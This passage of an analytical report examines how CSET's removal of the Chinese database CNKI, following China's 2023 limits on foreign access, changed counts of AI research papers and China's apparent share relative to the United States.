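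It is also unclear what leading in AI would mean. Ding (2023) argued in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee that a country's innovations alone are a misleading measure of its ability to turn technology into lasting economic growth, which also depends on how widely its businesses and institutions adopt the technology. Ding noted that the argument applies less to military uses. Papers on routine applications might be an early sign of adoption, but a paper about AI in factories does not show that any factory uses it.

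Analysts disagree about what China is trying to achieve. Hannas and colleagues concluded from the 850 papers they studied that China's claims to be working toward AGI were genuine. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and that they pursue AI at every level, from chips to applications, because they want to use it.

CSET warns against treating its research comparisons as a "singular indicator" of which country is winning. It also looks at patents, investment, companies' capabilities and market shares, and governance.

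Comparing the AI systems themselves is a more direct test. According to an AI index described in the American Enterprise Institute's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*, a DeepSeek model matched the most advanced American AI in February 2025. When the index came out, the top model from the American company Anthropic was 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese counterpart. China ranked first in the index for both publications and citations, so leading in research had not given it the lead in models, though the gap was small.

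## Can the comparison still be made today?

CSET can no longer use the merged corpus to repeat Chou's comparison, because it has dropped CNKI. CNKI is still running, and foreign universities can subscribe to most of it. But four of the six sources Chou used are no longer in the corpus, so CSET would have to rebuild both of his trend lines.

### China's limits on foreign access

On March 17, 2023, CNKI's operator, Tongfang Knowledge Network Technology, notified foreign subscribers that they would lose access to some databases on April 1. These included theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the national population census, Han reported in the South China Morning Post article *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*. The company cited rules on sending data abroad that had taken effect in September 2022 and require security reviews of "important" or large transfers.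 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, wrote those rules and had been investigating CNKI since June 2022 over sensitive information about major projects and core technologies.

The limits did not affect China Academic Journals, the CNKI database that matters most for counting papers because it covers almost every Chinese journal. Some of its articles were removed because of copyright problems that arose after an antitrust investigation of CNKI. The effects also varied between subscribers. In Hong Kong, Baptist University readers kept access to theses, according to HKBU Library's *Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023* (2023). Lingnan University Library (2023) lost access to theses and announced on July 10 that it had been restored.

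Scholars objected mainly that foreigners would understand China less well, but two of their worries also concern publication counts. In Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023), Hermann Aubié of the University of Turku said CNKI was perhaps the only place to find good scholars at obscure provincial institutions. William Hurst of Cambridge feared that wider limits would put more pressure on Chinese academics to publish abroad. If that happened, part of the growth in English-language databases would come from researchers changing journals.

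In the Council on East Asian Libraries' *Joint statement* (2023), four librarians' associations deplored the loss of material that libraries had already paid for and in some cases owned permanently. They asked for a timetable, full access and compensation. They also asked CNKI to stop deleting withdrawn items from its indexes. This last request matters most for counting, because an analyst can count a paper without downloading it but needs its index record.

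Baptist University's library had expected the suspension to last three to six months. At the University of California it lasted about a year. Theses, yearbooks and census data returned there in March and April 2024, according to *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice from CDL, the university's digital library. That April, CNKI's distributor, East View, announced in *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* that conference proceedings had also returned, but it still listed patents and CNKI's citation database as suspended.

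Messingschlager (2026), in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, says access to Chinese sources is now "selective, revocable, and bounded by opaque lines". Messingschlager argues that the gaps are unlikely to be random, because politically sensitive material is more likely to go missing. If so, a count of the papers still available could miss military AI papers more often than papers on a topic like teaching.

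### Did American research prompt the limits?

There is some evidence, from unnamed sources, that research by CSET and other American think tanks contributed to China's limits on foreign access to its data. Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* summarizes a 2023 Wall Street Journal report. According to the Journal's sources, American think-tank studies that used public Chinese data alarmed senior officials in Beijing, who then curtailed foreign access at least partly for that reason. The sources pointed to work by CSET and the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

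One of the CSET studies, *Silicon Twist*, used thousands of purchasing records to examine the Chinese military's access to American-designed AI chips. Another looked at how China tracks and recruits talent abroad. CSET confirmed to the Journal that it had used CNKI, but said it did not know what had triggered the limits. Chou's brief is not among the studies that Bloomberg mentions. The Journal's account is compatible with the official one, since worried officials could use rules on sensitive data to act.

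CSET researchers argued in Time that the restrictions would hurt China, because analysts without good data are more likely to exaggerate the threat it poses. But the immediate effect of losing CNKI is to make China's output look smaller in paper counts.

### When CNKI left the corpus

CSET probably removed CNKI in November 2023. *Identifying AI Research*, which CSET published that July, used a corpus that still included CNKI. The corpus's change log, maintained by ETO, lists an update for "new underlying data sources" on November 22. By April 2024, CSET had stated publicly that the corpus no longer included CNKI or Dimensions, in an appendix to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. CSET had added OpenAlex and two other large indexes of scholarly work, The Lens and Semantic Scholar.

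The April 2023 limits may have contributed to the removal. In CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data*, a spokeswoman confirmed that the center had received notice of changes to its CNKI access that March. The documentation for ETO's Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends, also attributes the difficulty of getting Chinese-language data to "Chinese policies", without naming any.

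Other facts fit this explanation less well. CNKI's main journal database stayed open to libraries, and CNKI did not reappear in the corpus after its theses and proceedings returned in 2024. But CSET needed records in bulk, so its terms may have differed from a university library's. The rules on Chinese data also don't explain why CSET dropped Dimensions at about the same time.

The corpus has changed again since then. In August 2026 its documentation listed five sources: The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Web of Science, which was still included in April 2024, was no longer listed. Only arXiv and Papers with Code remain from the six sources of 2022, so the current corpus cannot reproduce even the count in which Chou excluded CNKI.

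ETO calls the corpus's coverage of Chinese publications incomplete. It says earlier versions covered Chinese journals better, but that it and many other organizations outside China have lost access to those sources. Japanese, at 5 percent, is now the most common language for titles in the corpus after English, although ETO ranks Chinese second in academic publishing.

### A smaller world total

The change greatly affected the AI Index, which used CSET's data at the time. The figures below are world totals for AI papers in successive editions, including Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and *AI Index Report 2026*.

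| Edition | Source | Papers counted | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CSET corpus with CNKI | English and Chinese | Almost 500,000 in 2021 |
| 2024 | CSET corpus without CNKI | English | 242,000 in 2022 |
| 2025 | OpenAlex | English, computer science only | 243,000 in 2023 |
| 2026 | OpenAlex | English, computer science only | 258,000 in 2024 |

The 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's report gives growth of 1.1 percent from 2021 to 2022, which implies a 2021 total of about 240,000, roughly half the previous edition's figure for that year. Yet a footnote says that the numbers "differ slightly" from those in the previous edition, and the chapter still describes them as covering English- and Chinese-language papers. Only the appendix makes clear that CSET used an English-language subset. CSET had also updated its AI classifier, so the loss of CNKI may not account for all of the missing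 papers.

Our World in Data, which republishes CSET's figures by country, was also slow to change its description. In November 2025, its *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) still described the series as "English- and Chinese-language scholarly publications". By April 2026, Our World in Data had corrected this to papers with an English title or abstract and added a warning about Chinese journals. CSET had removed CNKI about two years before the old description was archived, so the new wording does not mean that the Chinese papers disappeared in 2026.

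### China's share today

China still publishes the most AI research in every recent count, but its share varies widely from one count to another. ETO's Almanac, which now covers 2019 to 2024, counts about 460,000 English-language AI articles from China and about 262,000 from the United States. China also leads in highly cited articles (the top 10 percent in each year), 33 percent to 24 percent. The United States was ahead on this measure in ETO's figures for 2017 to 2022.

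All the counts in this table require English text or cover English-language papers. The first row is from *Identifying AI Research*, whose corpus still included CNKI.

| Count | Years | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's AI classifier, with CNKI | 2010 onward | 38% | 14% |
| ETO, article on global AI research | 2017–2022 | 25% | 18% |
| ETO, Research Almanac | 2019–2024 | 25% | 14% |
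| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | 2023 | 23.2% | 9.2% |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |

ETO and Stanford HAI both use full counting, but they calculate percentages differently. ETO divides a country's papers by all papers. Stanford HAI's shares, including "unknown", add up to 100 percent, so it evidently divides by the total of all countries' credits, which makes each share somewhat smaller.

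Missing data almost certainly explains why China's share of papers in the AI Index fell by more than five percentage points from 2023 to 2024. Papers without a known country rose from 20.7 percent of the total in 2023 to 39.3 percent in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in OpenAlex's records. Excluding those papers, China's share is 29 percent and the American share is about 12 percent in both years.

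The OpenAlex study *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* puts China's share higher, at nearly 36 percent in 2025. It uses fractional counting and may have treated papers without a known country differently.

### How much of the difference is due to CNKI?

In the first two rows of the table, China's share falls from 38 percent with CNKI to 25 percent without it, but that 13-point drop may not be an accurate measure of CNKI's contribution.

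The arithmetic is at least plausible. Suppose a corpus has 100 AI papers, 38 of them Chinese and 14 American, and CSET removes 17 of the Chinese papers and nothing else. Of the 83 that remain, 21 are Chinese (25 percent) and 14 American (17 percent), close to what ETO found.

However, CSET also replaced Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph with three other sources between the two counts, which may have added more papers from some countries than from others. The earlier count excluded papers without any citation links, while ETO mentions no such filter. Differences in how often the sources record an author's institution could also shift the shares.

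The counts also cover different years, which probably hides part of the effect of the changes in sources and methods. The count with CNKI starts in 2010, when China's share of AI papers was lower, while ETO's starts in 2017. The later period should have raised China's share. Since the share fell instead, the changes in sources and methods may have lowered it by more than 13 points.

Papers with no English text did not contribute to the drop, because neither count included them. Any papers lost from the later count when CNKI was removed must therefore have had an English title or abstract. To measure how much removing CNKI contributed to the drop, CSET would need to run one classifier on the same years of a single corpus, with and without CNKI, as Chou did with keywords.

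### Could OpenAlex replace CNKI?

OpenAlex, the obvious candidate because it is free and anyone can download all of it, covers Chinese journals poorly. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared its coverage of 1,987 leading Chinese-language journals, on a list compiled by Peking University Library, with that of Wanfang Data, a Chinese commercial database that competes with CNKI. One co-author works for Wanfang, which gave the team access to its full records.

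OpenAlex included 734 of the journals, or 37 percent. It had about 1.5 million articles from those journals, or 24 percent of the 6.5 million in Wanfang. If the missing journals publish about as much as the others, OpenAlex has around 9 percent of the articles from the whole list. Coverage was similar in industrial technology, the Chinese library category that includes computing, where OpenAlex had 34 percent of the journals and 27 percent of their articles.

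More than 94 percent of the Chinese articles that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenAlex came from Microsoft Academic Graph, and OpenAlex has added few since that service closed. Chou's 2022 brief also used Microsoft Academic Graph as a source besides CNKI, so his count without CNKI probably included some articles from Chinese-language journals.

The records that OpenAlex does have are often too incomplete for a comparison of countries:

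- Only 44 percent of the articles have an institution that OpenAlex has identified, so an automated count would leave most of them without a country.
- Only 7 percent include references, which makes citation counts unreliable.
- Most have the wrong language label, with 92 percent marked as English, though OpenAlex has since improved its labels.

The missing literature is still large. According to official Chinese statistics cited by Zhang and colleagues, Chinese-language journals published about 997,300 natural science articles in 2023. Researchers in China published about 728,700 that year in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, part of Web of Science. These figures are for science in general, and AI researchers may have moved further toward English.

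Wanfang would be a better substitute for CNKI than OpenAlex if an analyst could get Wanfang's records in bulk. The analyst could then count papers with and without Wanfang, as Chou did with CNKI. The result would measure what Chinese journals add today but would not extend Chou's trend lines, because both the Chinese and English-language sources would be different.
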